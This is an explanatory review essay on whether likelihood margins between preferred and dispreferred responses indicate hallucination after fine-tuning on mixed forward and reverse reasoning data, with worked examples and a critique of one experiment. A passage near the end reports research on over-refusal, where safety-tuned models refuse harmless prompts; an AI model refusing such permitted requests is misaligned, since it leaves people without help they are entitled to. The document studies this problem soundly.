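# Likelihood margins between preferred and dispreferred responses as a test for hallucination after fine-tuning on mixed data

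## What a likelihood margin is and what it is meant to show

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. A likelihood margin is the gap between the probability a model gives a good response and the probability it gives a bad one to the same question. Researchers can compute the margin without having the model write anything, so tracking it takes little compute during fine-tuning, the further training of a working model on a smaller set of examples. Some researchers treat a narrow margin, or a rising probability of the bad response, as a sign that fine-tuning has made the model hallucinate, which usually means producing output that is wrong but reads as if it were right. The literature uses both "margin" and "hallucination" loosely, so whether this interpretation holds depends largely on which sense of each term is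 meant.

### Scoring a fixed response

A model writes one token at a time. To score a response that already exists, a researcher feeds in the question and the response together and reads off, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. The probability of the whole response is the product of these numbers. For a question x and a response y of n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

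Multiplying many probabilities below one soon gives a tiny number, so researchers add their natural logarithms instead. The sum is the response's log-likelihood, measured in nats. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response. If two responses differ by one nat, one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

Under teacher forcing, the model scores each token of a response given the response's actual earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how the evaluator joins the question to a pre-specified answer and obtains predictions for every answer token in a single pass through the network. In ordinary use, a model that writes a wrong token must continue from it, but under teacher forcing the model still predicts the next token from the given text.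 *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) discusses this mismatch under its usual name, exposure bias.

Long responses have lower log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. The common remedy is to divide by the length and then average over a set of N examples, which gives the average log-probability, or ALP:

ALP = (1/N) × the sum, over all examples, of (1/n) log p(y | x)

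Write y+ for the preferred response, the one the experimenter wants, and y− for the dispreferred one. The likelihood margin is then

Δ = ALP(y+) − ALP(y−)

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, use this Δ, counting at most the first 1,000 tokens of each response. They measure it at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) on a probe set, a small fixed set of questions and responses.

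Suppose a question has two three-token answers, y+ and y−. The model gives the tokens of y+ probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and those of y− probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.36 and 0.144, so y+ is 2.5 times as likely. The log-likelihoods are −1.02 and −1.94, a gap of 0.92 nats, and dividing by three tokens gives a Δ of 0.31. Only the first token's probability differs between the answers, so the other two tokens just lower the average. If both answers were extended to 1,000 tokens, with the added tokens equally probable in each, Δ would shrink to about 0.0009 while the odds stayed at 2.5 to 1.

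### How fine-tuning moves these numbers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the likelihood of given responses to given questions. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for instance, the questions are physics problems and the responses are expert solutions. Training lowers the loss

L(SFT) = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

again with teacher forcing at every token. No bad response appears in this formula. Whatever happens to the likelihood of y− during SFT is a side effect of training on something else, and the loss curve does not register it.

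Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between two hidden rewards. They showed that the reward of a response can take the form β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], plus a term that depends on the question alone and so cancels when two responses to one question are compared. Here p₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training ties the new model to the old one. The loss for a pair is

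L(DPO) = −log σ(M), where M = β log [p(y+ | x) / p₀(y+ | x)] − β log [p(y− | x) / p₀(y− | x)]

and σ(M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−M)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, M is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the likelihood of y+ up and that of y− down, with more weight on pairs whose rewards stand in the wrong order. The two pushes act on shared parameters, however, and the loss measures only their difference.

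### Four quantities that pass for a margin

M in the DPO loss is the reward margin, which differs from Δ in more than scale. The table lists it with the other quantities that papers call a margin or use like one.

| Quantity | Definition | In the three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Summed gap | Log-likelihood of y+ minus log-likelihood of y− | 0.92 nats |
| Per-token gap (Δ) | ALP of y+ minus ALP of y− | 0.31 nats per token |
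| Reward margin (M) | Growth of the summed gap since the reference model, times β | 0.09, if the reference model gave both answers equal likelihood and β is 0.1 |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs in which y+ is at least as likely as y− | 100% (one pair, in the right order) |

The summed and per-token gaps can have opposite signs. If y+ has ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, and y− has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, then y− leads by 0.85 nats in total, but y+ leads by 0.47 nats per token. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) argues for the average, partly because sums penalize long responses and partly because the average is close to the quantity that guides generation. It builds a training method on that average. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports both versions but questions the average, arguing that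 there is no clear way to sample from length-normalized likelihoods, so an ordering based on them may mean little in practice. That doubt seems right for ordinary sampling, since only the summed gap gives the odds that the model writes one exact response rather than the other. But the sum is nearly useless for comparing long responses of unequal length, which is presumably why Deng and colleagues normalize.

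A reward margin measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive while the current model still favors the dispreferred response. Suppose the reference model gives a one-token y+ a probability of 0.1 and y− a probability of 0.8, and DPO moves these to 0.3 and 0.6. With β at 0.1, the reward margin is 0.14, yet y− is still twice as likely as y+. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive reward margin) from ranking accuracy, which depends only on the current model's likelihoods. The two differ widely in practice. After DPO, Meng and colleagues found the likelihoods in the right order for only about half of their training pairs. But ranking accuracy ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 nats counts the same as a lead of 50.

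Researchers who compute the same quantity may interpret it differently. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports a "preference margin" for models that describe images, defined as the per-token log-probability of a corrected description minus that of the model's original, hallucinated one. Corrections written by a proprietary model gave a large negative margin, while corrections written by the model itself gave margins centered near zero. The paper treats the margin as a measure of how far the corrected text is from the model's own style. A per-token gap reflects wording as well as truth, so a researcher who wants it to measure truth has to hold wording roughly constant.

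### What "mixed data" mixes

Fine-tuning data is mixed when it combines kinds of examples that may train the model toward different behaviors. The term covers at least three mixtures, and the role of y− is quite different in each.

Deng and colleagues mixed 1,000 forward reasoning problems with 1,000 reversed versions. A forward problem might be to find a gas molecule's kinetic energy from its temperature, and the reversed version would be to find the temperature from the energy. For each problem, y+ is its own worked answer and y− is the answer to its reversed counterpart, so every y− is also a correct training target for another problem.

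Another mixture combines known with unknown facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested what a model already knew by asking it each question under ten different prompts and collecting its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. A fact counted as Unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of fixed size with varying shares of Unknown facts. These datasets contain one correct answer per question and no y−, so a likelihood margin can be computed only after someone chooses a wrong answer for comparison.

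Preference data contains both good and poor responses to the same question. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) trains on both at once, with an SFT loss on the good response and a penalty that grows when the poor one becomes relatively likely. The poor response is never a target here, so a rise in its likelihood is unwelcome for any question. This is not true of a reversed answer, which the model is supposed to learn for its own question.

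### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" most commonly means a false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In its example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday, to be answered only if known, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers disagree about which errors should count. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors and exclude answers such as "I am not sure but maybe". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*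 (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes to cover all the variants by defining hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world, in a form the user can observe. Under that definition, a rise in the probability of a false statement is not a hallucination unless the model outputs the statement.

A hallucination can also be an answer that belongs to another question. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this sense to explain why SFT might make hallucination worse. The model responds to question A with an answer or phrases it learned for question B. Deng and colleagues' y− is a hallucination of this type. Every sentence in such an answer may be true, as when a question about temperature is answered with a correct derivation of the molecule's energy.

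Work on known and unknown facts uses a narrower sense of hallucination: an error on something the model used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explicitly adopts this definition. In its example, a model learns that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece and then makes errors about real cities such as Milan. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday would count only if an earlier version of the model had known the date. The definition suits the study of fine-tuning well because it compares a model before and after training, but it leaves out errors that were there from the start.

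### Three views of the margin

Deng and colleagues treat changes in the ALP of y− as an indicator of hallucination. When training on their forward and reverse mixture left only a narrow margin Δ, they took this as evidence that the model had become worse at distinguishing its learned strategies from hallucination. Theory gives some reason to expect likelihoods to be related to errors. Kalai and colleagues turn a pretrained model into a classifier that labels a text valid when its probability exceeds a threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). They prove that the model's rate of generated errors is at least twice that classifier's error rate, less two correction terms that are often small. But the bound concerns all plausible texts and an absolute threshold, so it does not cover a margin between two chosen responses, even though the intuition is similar.

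One objection from research on preference optimization is that the margin leaves out too much. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely even though preference training lowers its loss. The gap between y+ and y− can widen while both become less likely. The lost probability must then go to other responses, good or bad, which Δ does not measure.

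On the remaining view, only written answers count. Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues use behavioural tests, in which they check the model's written answer against the correct one. Kim and colleagues also label errors from written answers, but ask each question in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings, to see whether any version produces the correct answer. Such tests measure the behaviour people worry about, but they need questions with checkable answers. They can also miss a change in the model's probabilities that has not yet changed its answers. In the three-token example, the probability of the first token of y− could rise from 0.2 to 0.45 while that of y+ stayed at 0.5. The summed gap would fall from 0.92 to 0.11 nats, but a model that always writes its most likely next token would still give the same correct answer.

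## Why training on good answers can make bad answers more likely

A small pilot experiment for ORPO shows the side effect. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that has a chosen and a rejected response for each chat prompt. They also recorded the log-likelihood of the rejected responses for each batch. The log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and at times the rejected responses were more likely than the chosen ones.

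Hong and colleagues point out that the SFT loss, a cross-entropy, has no term that penalizes rejected responses. The missing penalty doesn't explain why those responses become more likely. The probabilities at one position must sum to one, so a step that raises the probability of the correct token there lowers the combined probability of the others. If the chosen response opens with "Yes" and the rejected one with "No", training on the chosen response should make "No" a less likely opening. For the rejected response to become more likely overall, what the model learns at one position must carry over to other positions, where the preceding text is different. Hong and colleagues suggest part of the explanation when they say that SFT moves the model toward the domain of the data, in this case dialogue. Both responses become more likely because both are dialogue.

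### One training step in three factors

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for this carry-over, which Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives at greater length. Suppose the model takes one training step on question x with answer y. The formula estimates how much the step changes the log-probability of every possible answer to another question, x′:

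change in log p(· | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The derivation has three stages. A first-order Taylor expansion writes the change in log-probability as a gradient times the change in the model's parameters. Gradient descent then supplies that change in parameters, which is −η times the gradient of the loss on the training example. Finally, the chain rule splits both gradients at the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

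pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

A small invented example illustrates the three factors. A model chooses among three one-token answers, Paris, Rome and Oslo. It trains on the question "What is the capital of France?" with the answer Paris, and the observed question is "What is the capital of Italy?"

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target. For cross-entropy it equals p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives Paris, Rome and Oslo probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the French question, then G is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Because of the minus sign in the formula, the update pushes Paris up and the other two down. This push weakens as the model learns, and once Paris has a probability of 0.99, its entry in G has shrunk from −0.5 to −0.01.

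K measures how similar the two questions are to the model. It is the product of the logits' gradients for x′ and for x, so it is large when the parameter changes that affect one question also affect the other. K is generally a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, but in this example it can be a single number, say 1 between the French question and itself, 0.5 between the French and Italian questions, and close to 0 between the French question and a request for a poem. With η at 0.1, the step changes the logits for the Italian question by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), or (0.025, −0.015, −0.010).

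A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so A subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities for x′, from each logit's change. As a matrix, A is I − 1pᵀ. If the model gives Paris, Rome and Oslo probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the Italian question, the weighted average is −0.0105.

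| Answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.1000 | 0.8000 | 0.1000 |
| Change in logit (−η K G) | +0.0250 | −0.0150 | −0.0100 |
| Change in log-probability (after A) | +0.0355 | −0.0045 | +0.0005 |
| Probability after the step | 0.1036 | 0.7964 | 0.1000 |

Training the model on a true answer made a false answer to a different question more likely. Rome's lead over Paris shrank by 0.04 nats. Oslo also became very slightly more likely, because its logit fell by slightly less than the average. If the training data also contained the Italian question with the answer Rome, training on that example would have the opposite effect, and the outcome would depend on the balance between the two.

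The thesis shows the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. After one large training step on an image of a 4, the network assigned a higher probability to "4" when given an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its prediction for an image of a 0 barely changed.

The formula needs one extension for language models, because a response has many tokens and each depends on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the input at each position is the question plus the true response so far. The formula then applies at every position of the observed response, and the effects of all the trained tokens add up. K now compares texts that each consist of a question and part of a response, which matters a great deal for answers that belong to another question.

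The formula describes a single small step of plain gradient descent and drops terms of order η². To cover a whole training run, the thesis also assumes that the ranking of training examples by their effect on x′ stays fairly stable. It checks this on the digits, where it roughly holds. For language models the support is mostly indirect and comes from testing whether the curves the assumption predicts appear in experiments.

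### The fate of fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from HH-RLHF and, in separate runs, from UltraFeedback, another dataset of preferred and less preferred responses. They fine-tuned open models on the preferred responses, using Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion). For a probe set of 500 training questions, they chose 14 types of response and tracked the average log-likelihood of each type during training.

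Nine of the types are attempts to answer the question: the preferred response, the dispreferred response, three rephrasings of each, and the model's own answer before fine-tuning. Some rephrasings change only the wording, while others keep the form but change the meaning. For the prompt "How do you cheat in poker?", the preferred response is "What do you mean by cheating?" A rephrasing of the first kind is "Could you clarify what you mean by cheating?", and one of the second kind is "What do you mean by playing?" Three more types are good English that does not address the question: the preferred answer to another training question, the preferred answer to a test question, and an unrelated sentence written by ChatGPT. The last two types are scrambled words.

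| Response, scored after the probe question | Log-likelihood during SFT |
|---|---|
| The preferred response to that question | Rises throughout |
| Rephrasings of the preferred response | Rises, then falls |
| Preferred answers to test questions | Rises, then falls |
| Preferred answers to other training questions | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the preferred response |
| Scrambled words | Falls throughout |

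The trends were similar across the models, and most fit the formula well. The model processes scrambled text very differently from the training answers, so K is small and training on those answers does almost nothing to raise the scrambled text's probability. Its probability falls because probabilities must sum to one. A rephrasing is similar to the trained response, so its probability rises too at first.

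The later fall is harder to explain. According to the thesis, the upward push on a rephrasing weakens as G shrinks, until the downward push outweighs it. But the entries of G always sum to zero, so the upward push on the trained token and the downward push on its rivals shrink by the same amount, and something else must change the balance. Early training may mostly teach the model a style and vocabulary that the rephrasing shares with the trained response, while later training teaches it the exact wording, which makes the rephrasing less likely. The published curves are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

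Preferred answers to test questions resemble the training answers in tone and purpose more than ChatGPT's unrelated sentences do, so training should push their log-likelihood up for longer, and it did generally start to fall later. However, the similarity that matters is similarity within the model, which can differ from what a reader would expect. Ren and Sutherland noticed that two texts generated by the same language model can be close in K even if their subjects are unrelated.

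Ren and Sutherland trained for several epochs (passes through the data), and the likelihood of most responses that fit the question rose at first and fell later. In the ORPO pilot, Hong and colleagues may have recorded only the early part of such a curve. If so, a rise in the likelihood of rejected responses early in SFT is a normal stage of learning a domain, not a sign of damage.

### Answers that belong to another question

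The most important curve for hallucination shows the likelihood of a preferred answer when it is scored after a different training question. This likelihood kept rising, though ideally it would fall, because the answer makes no sense after that question.

The thesis gives two reasons why a misplaced answer can become more likely after the probe question. First, when the model trains on the probe question and its proper answer, other answers in the same style also become more likely. Second, the misplaced answer is the training target for another question in the dataset. Each time the model trains on that pair, some of the increase in likelihood carries over to the probe question, and this effect should be stronger when the two questions are alike.

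Preferred answers to test questions are a control. They come from the same dataset as the training answers and have much the same style, but the model never trains on them, so training affects their likelihood only through their similarity to the answers it does use. Their likelihood curve turns down, while the curve for misplaced training answers does not. Direct training is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

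The rise is less clear as evidence about the model's behavior, because likelihood is measured with teacher forcing, which conditions each token on the answer's earlier tokens. After the first 20 tokens of a memorized answer, the model can predict the 21st largely from those 20, whatever the question was. Suppose a misplaced answer has 50 tokens, and training lowers the probability of the first from 0.01 to 0.001 but raises that of each later token from 0.5 to 0.6. The log-likelihood of the answer goes up by 6.6 nats, although the model has become ten times less likely to start writing it. A rising curve can therefore mean that the model has learned to finish the answer once it is given the beginning. Distinguishing this from a real tendency to give the answer would require measuring the likelihood of the opening tokens separately, since averaging over the whole response hides it.

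In these runs, the likelihood of the proper answer rose faster than that of the misplaced one, so the margin between them would have widened during training even as the wrong answer became more likely. Someone watching only the margin would have missed the problem. The theory more directly supports treating a rise in the likelihood of y− as a warning sign than treating a narrow margin as one. A margin stays narrow when the misplaced answer gains almost as much likelihood as the proper one. According to the formula, this is most likely when the model trains on both answers and treats the two questions as very similar, as with a reasoning problem and its reverse.

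### From likelihood to hallucination

Ren and Sutherland offer the rising curve as a "hypothetical explanation" of why fine-tuning strengthens "specific types of hallucination", such as giving one question's answer to another. They connect models' repetition of simple phrases with DPO and what they call the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability to the model's most likely one. The thesis applies the explanation to a single type of hallucination and leaves other types to other mechanisms. Its SFT curves record likelihoods, and it does not count how often the fine-tuned models wrote an answer that belonged to another question.

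The thesis cites, as outside support, a classification by Ravichander and colleagues (2025) in *HALoGEN*, a benchmark built on about 150,000 responses from 14 language models. They traced false statements back to the text models train on before fine-tuning, and sorted them into three types. In a type A error, the training text contained the correct fact, but the model still got it wrong. In a type B error, the training text contained the false statement, or one that was correct in its original context but false outside it. In a type C error, the training text contained neither the correct nor the incorrect fact, and the model overgeneralized.

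The thesis identifies its misplaced answers with type B and gives an example from programming. A user asks for code that calculates an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, with the library scikit-learn. The model's code tries to import a function called "fscore", which the library does not have. People use that word in forum posts about the measure, and the model has reused it as a function name.

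Such errors are more common in some subjects than in others. Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of web text for the names of software packages that eight models had invented, and found between 38% and 72% of them. Many were real names of other things, such as a module that existed only inside someone's own project or a class within another package. Type B errors were rare when models described meetings between historical figures that never took place, because the two names seldom appeared in the same document. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the text often contained the correct one, which makes the error type A.

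The package figures rest on only 25 to 73 names per model. Of the eight models, only OLMo has public training data, and it had the lowest share, 28 of 73. For the others, the researchers searched a public collection that may not resemble what the developers used. Finding a name in the text also does not prove that the model got it from there, and Ravichander and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

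The more serious limitation for the argument about fine-tuning is that type B concerns pretraining. The classification identifies where the material for an error came from, and Ravichander and colleagues did not compare models before and after SFT. Their results show that models reuse text outside its proper setting, at least in code, but not that SFT makes this more frequent, which is the part of the hypothesis the likelihood curves were meant to support.

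### Later tests of leakage

Later studies have looked for leakage between questions in the text models generate, and some use larger models than Ren and Sutherland did. None repeats their experiment exactly, but together they test the main steps of the argument.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) gives the most direct demonstration. After training on one invented text in which vermilion is the color associated with joy, a model also used "vermilion" for the color of human skin, sand and polluted water. The word displaced answers to which the model had previously assigned high probability. This leak is visible in the output and can be traced to a specific training example. The paper also reports that the keyword's probability before training predicts how far it will spread. The A K G formula gives a reason to expect some such relationship, since G is larger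 when the model assigns the trained word a low probability.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula itself to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They study over-refusal, in which a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, as it should, also refuses harmless ones such as "How to kill a python process". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest about 75%, but they also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

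Lu and colleagues then approximated K for only the first token of the response. K was high between harmful prompts and those that only looked harmful, and it remained fairly stable throughout training, as the thesis assumes. Before the safety training, they also added a stage that taught the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, which lowered K between them. The same safety training then produced fewer mistaken refusals and kept most of its benefit. This is better evidence for the mechanism than matching curves would be, because changing the similarity changed the amount of leakage. However, XSTest, which supplied 250 prompts for the added stage, is also one of the five benchmarks they used to measure over-refusal.

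A refusal is a special case because it is a stock phrase that fits almost any prompt grammatically, and the model was trained on a thousand examples of it. A fact about one city has neither property. For facts, the closest evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who derive a similar formula, in which the effect of a new fact on an old one is the product of the learning rate, a term for the answers, and the overlap between the model's representations of the two subjects. They trained a model on 10,000 invented facts that assigned places to countries. When the places had random identifiers for names, the model's accuracy on previously learned facts fell by 2.1 percentage points from its peak. When the names resembled those of real cities, it fell by 10.3 points, and two intermediate kinds of name gave intermediate losses.

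Accuracy falls more on facts that resemble the trained ones, as the leakage hypothesis predicts. But the fall does not show which wrong answers replaced the right ones. The model may now place Milan in Greece, where the training put Bergadena, or it may only have become less reliable about Milan. All of these experiments also use short answers, which are largely determined by their first word or two. In a worked solution hundreds of tokens long, most of the likelihood comes from tokens after the opening, and a rise in the likelihood of those tokens is much weaker evidence that the model would give that solution to the wrong question.

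## The mixed-data experiment that reads a narrow margin as hallucination

In September 2025, Deng and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained models on long worked solutions to both problems in each pair of opposites. They set out to study training data, not hallucination. They wanted to know whether models would benefit from reverse problems, which go from answer to question, because most small reasoning datasets only go from question to answer. The models did benefit, but when the two kinds of problem were mixed, accuracy was usually lower than with reverse problems alone. Deng and colleagues then used likelihood margins to investigate why.

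### Turning a problem around

The forward half of the data is s1k, a public set of 1,000 problems chosen partly for difficulty and diversity. Each has a chain of reasoning and an answer written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Deng and colleagues used the same model to build the reverse half, r1k. They first gave R1 a question and its final answer and asked it to swap their roles, so that the answer became a new question and the old question became a statement that answers it. They then gave R1 the new question and asked for a step-by-step solution. Each reverse solution is therefore a new solution to a different problem, rather than the forward solution with its steps reversed.

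Their example starts from a forward problem that asks for any four positive integers a, b, c and d such that

a³ + b⁴ + c⁵ = d¹¹ and abc < 10⁵

The solution is based on the guess that all four numbers are powers of 2, and it uses the identity 2ᵗ + 2ᵗ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ = 2ᵗ⁺². For the exponents to fit, t must be a multiple of 4 and 5, t + 1 a multiple of 3, and t + 2 a multiple of 11. The value t = 20 works and gives the quadruple (128, 32, 16, 4). A final remark gives a second quadruple, (160, 16, 8, 4), found by computer.

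The reverse problem gives both quadruples and the general form aᵏ + bᵐ + cⁿ = dᵖ, and the task is to find the exponents. Its solution rewrites the first quadruple as powers of 2. Choosing m = 4 and n = 5 makes the second and third terms 2²⁰, and k = 3 makes the first term 2²¹. The sum is 2²², which equals 4¹¹, so p is 11. The same exponents work for the second quadruple.

For the forward question, y+ is the search for the quadruple and y− is the derivation of the exponents; for the reverse question, these are swapped. Both responses are mathematically sound and depend on the same sum, 2²¹ + 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ = 2²², so y− shares many numbers and steps with y+.

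The reverse question in this example also asks for the constraint on abc after stating it. A human reader would probably have caught this, but nobody checked r1k by hand. Deng and colleagues list the lack of manual checking as a limitation and accept that the reverse reasoning may contain subtle errors.

### The probe

The probe set consists of the 50 shortest problems in s1k and their 50 counterparts in r1k. Deng and colleagues judged that the first 1,000 tokens of each response were enough to show where y+ and y− diverge.

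They compared models trained on forward, reverse and mixed data, using five combinations of training data and test questions.

| Training data | Test questions | y+ | y− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Forward | Forward answer, a training target | Reverse answer, never a target |
| Reverse | Reverse | Reverse answer, a training target | Forward answer, never a target |
| Mixed | Mixed | The question's own answer, a training target | The paired answer, a target for the other question |
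| Forward | Reverse | Reverse answer, never a target | Forward answer, a target for the other question |
| Reverse | Forward | Forward answer, never a target | Reverse answer, a target for the other question |

Deng and colleagues call the first three combinations in-distribution and the last two out-of-distribution. In distribution, they take the y+ score to reflect the learned strategy and the y− score to reflect hallucination. Out of distribution, they take the y+ score to measure how well the model generalizes to the direction it did not train on, and the y− score to measure how likely it is to give an irrelevant or off-target response. Only the mixed model has trained on both y+ and y−, which makes its margin harder to compare with the others.

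The probe that produced the margin curves used 12 epochs of SFT, with scores taken every two epochs, followed by seven epochs of DPO with β set to 0.2 and scores taken after each epoch. The reported accuracy scores come from separate runs, with ten epochs of SFT and a β of 0.6. Deng and colleagues had tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.8 and found that 0.6 improved the mixed-data models most. At that setting, however, the likelihoods changed too little to show the dynamics clearly, so they chose a smaller β for the probe.

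Deng and colleagues don't give a model size for the margin curves, although the accuracy tables cover models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They also call the same 100 items a "probe training set" and a "mixed test dataset", so it is unclear what the probe models were trained on. The most natural reading is that they were trained on these items alone, 50 for a single direction and 100 for the mixture. If they were trained on the full datasets instead, the probe items would still have been among the training examples, since they come from s1k and r1k and the paper mentions no held-out portion. On either reading, the in-distribution curves show margins on questions the models were trained on.

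### Both likelihoods rise

During SFT, the in-distribution likelihood of y+ rose sharply, as expected for a training target. The likelihood of y− also rose, even in the single-direction models, which had never trained on it. Ren and Sutherland had observed the same side effect in chat models, and here it appeared in worked solutions.

Training on mixed data raised the likelihood of y− more than training on either direction alone, and the likelihood of y+ did not reach the level of the single-direction models. Those models kept a clear gap between the two responses, but the mixed model ended with a Δ of only 0.05 to 0.1. Deng and colleagues took this narrow margin as a sign of hallucination.

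A Δ of that size means that, on a geometric average, a token of y+ is 5% to 11% more probable than a token of y−. If both responses filled the 1,000-token window, the difference would total 50 to 100 nats, making y+ at least 10²¹ times as likely as y−. The margin is narrow only compared with the other models' margins, and the argument depends on that comparison.

Out of distribution, the models trained on reverse data assigned a higher likelihood to y+ and a lower one to y− than those trained on forward data. Deng and colleagues describe this as "lower hallucination rates", but they measured average log-probabilities and did not count how often the models hallucinated.

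DPO widened the mixed model's margin only slightly, even though it trains directly on these pairs, with the paired answer as the rejected response. Deng and colleagues also conclude that DPO moved probability from y− to irrelevant outputs, but their probe scores only y+ and y−, so it cannot show where the probability went.

They attribute this to conflicting signals in the mixed data. The model learns one answer to a forward question and a different answer to a closely related reverse question. Training on both pulls its parameters in competing directions, so it never forms a coherent preference for either answer. They treat Δ as an empirical stand-in for the change in log-probability in Ren and Sutherland's formula, with the forward and reverse questions as the similar inputs. They also suggest that consistent supervision helps explain why small curated datasets can produce better models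 than larger ones do.

The explanation is plausible, and Deng and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the amount of conflict while keeping everything else the same, but all their mixtures include both the forward and reversed versions of each problem. They could instead have mixed 500 forward problems with the reversed versions of 500 other problems. If the conflict between paired questions is the cause, the margin should then recover.

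### Accuracy on benchmarks

Deng and colleagues tested the fully trained models on three benchmarks: AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition; Math 500, which has 500 mathematics problems; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model family from Alibaba. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the three benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | 3B | 7B | 14B |
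|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (s1k) | 1,000 | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| Reverse (r1k) | 1,000 | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| Mixed, 500 of each | 1,000 | 24.5% | 40.3% | not reported |
| Mixed, all of both | 2,000 | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
| Mixed, all of both, then DPO | 2,000 | not reported | 38.6% | 55.9% |

The 7B results fit the idea of interference best. At equal size, the mixture did worse than either direction alone. Doubling the mixture lowered the average by a further 8.8 points, mostly because the Math 500 score fell from 71.8% to 56.0%. Replacing R1's forward solutions with those of a Gemini model lowered the 7B average by only 1.2 points. The total fall from 42.6% to 31.5% is probably too large to be noise. However, the larger mixture also gave the model twice as many updates over the same number of epochs, so overtraining could explain part of the drop. The much smaller 2.3-point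 deficit at equal size is a fairer measure of the effect of mixing.

At 14B, the mixture beat the forward data by three points but remained 3.8 points behind the reverse data. The lead over forward data came almost entirely from AIME, where the mixed model solved 30% of the thirty problems and the forward model 20%, a difference of three problems. The mixed model did slightly worse on Math 500 and slightly better on GPQA. Mixing did no obvious harm at this size compared with ordinary forward training, so it matters that the model size behind the margin curves is missing. The narrow margin went with a large loss of accuracy if the curves come from a 7B model, but with a higher score than the forward model's if they come from a 14B model.

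DPO raised the average score of the mixed models at both sizes, by 7.1 points at 7B and 2.3 points at 14B. The 7B model improved on every benchmark. The 14B model's gain again came from three AIME problems, which raised its AIME score from 30% to 40%, while its Math 500 score fell from 81.6% to 81.2% and its GPQA score from 49.1% to 46.4%. The same DPO pairs lowered the average of the 7B forward model by 2.3 points and that of the 7B reverse model by 2.8. Even after DPO, both mixed models scored below the models of the same size that had only had SFT on reverse data.

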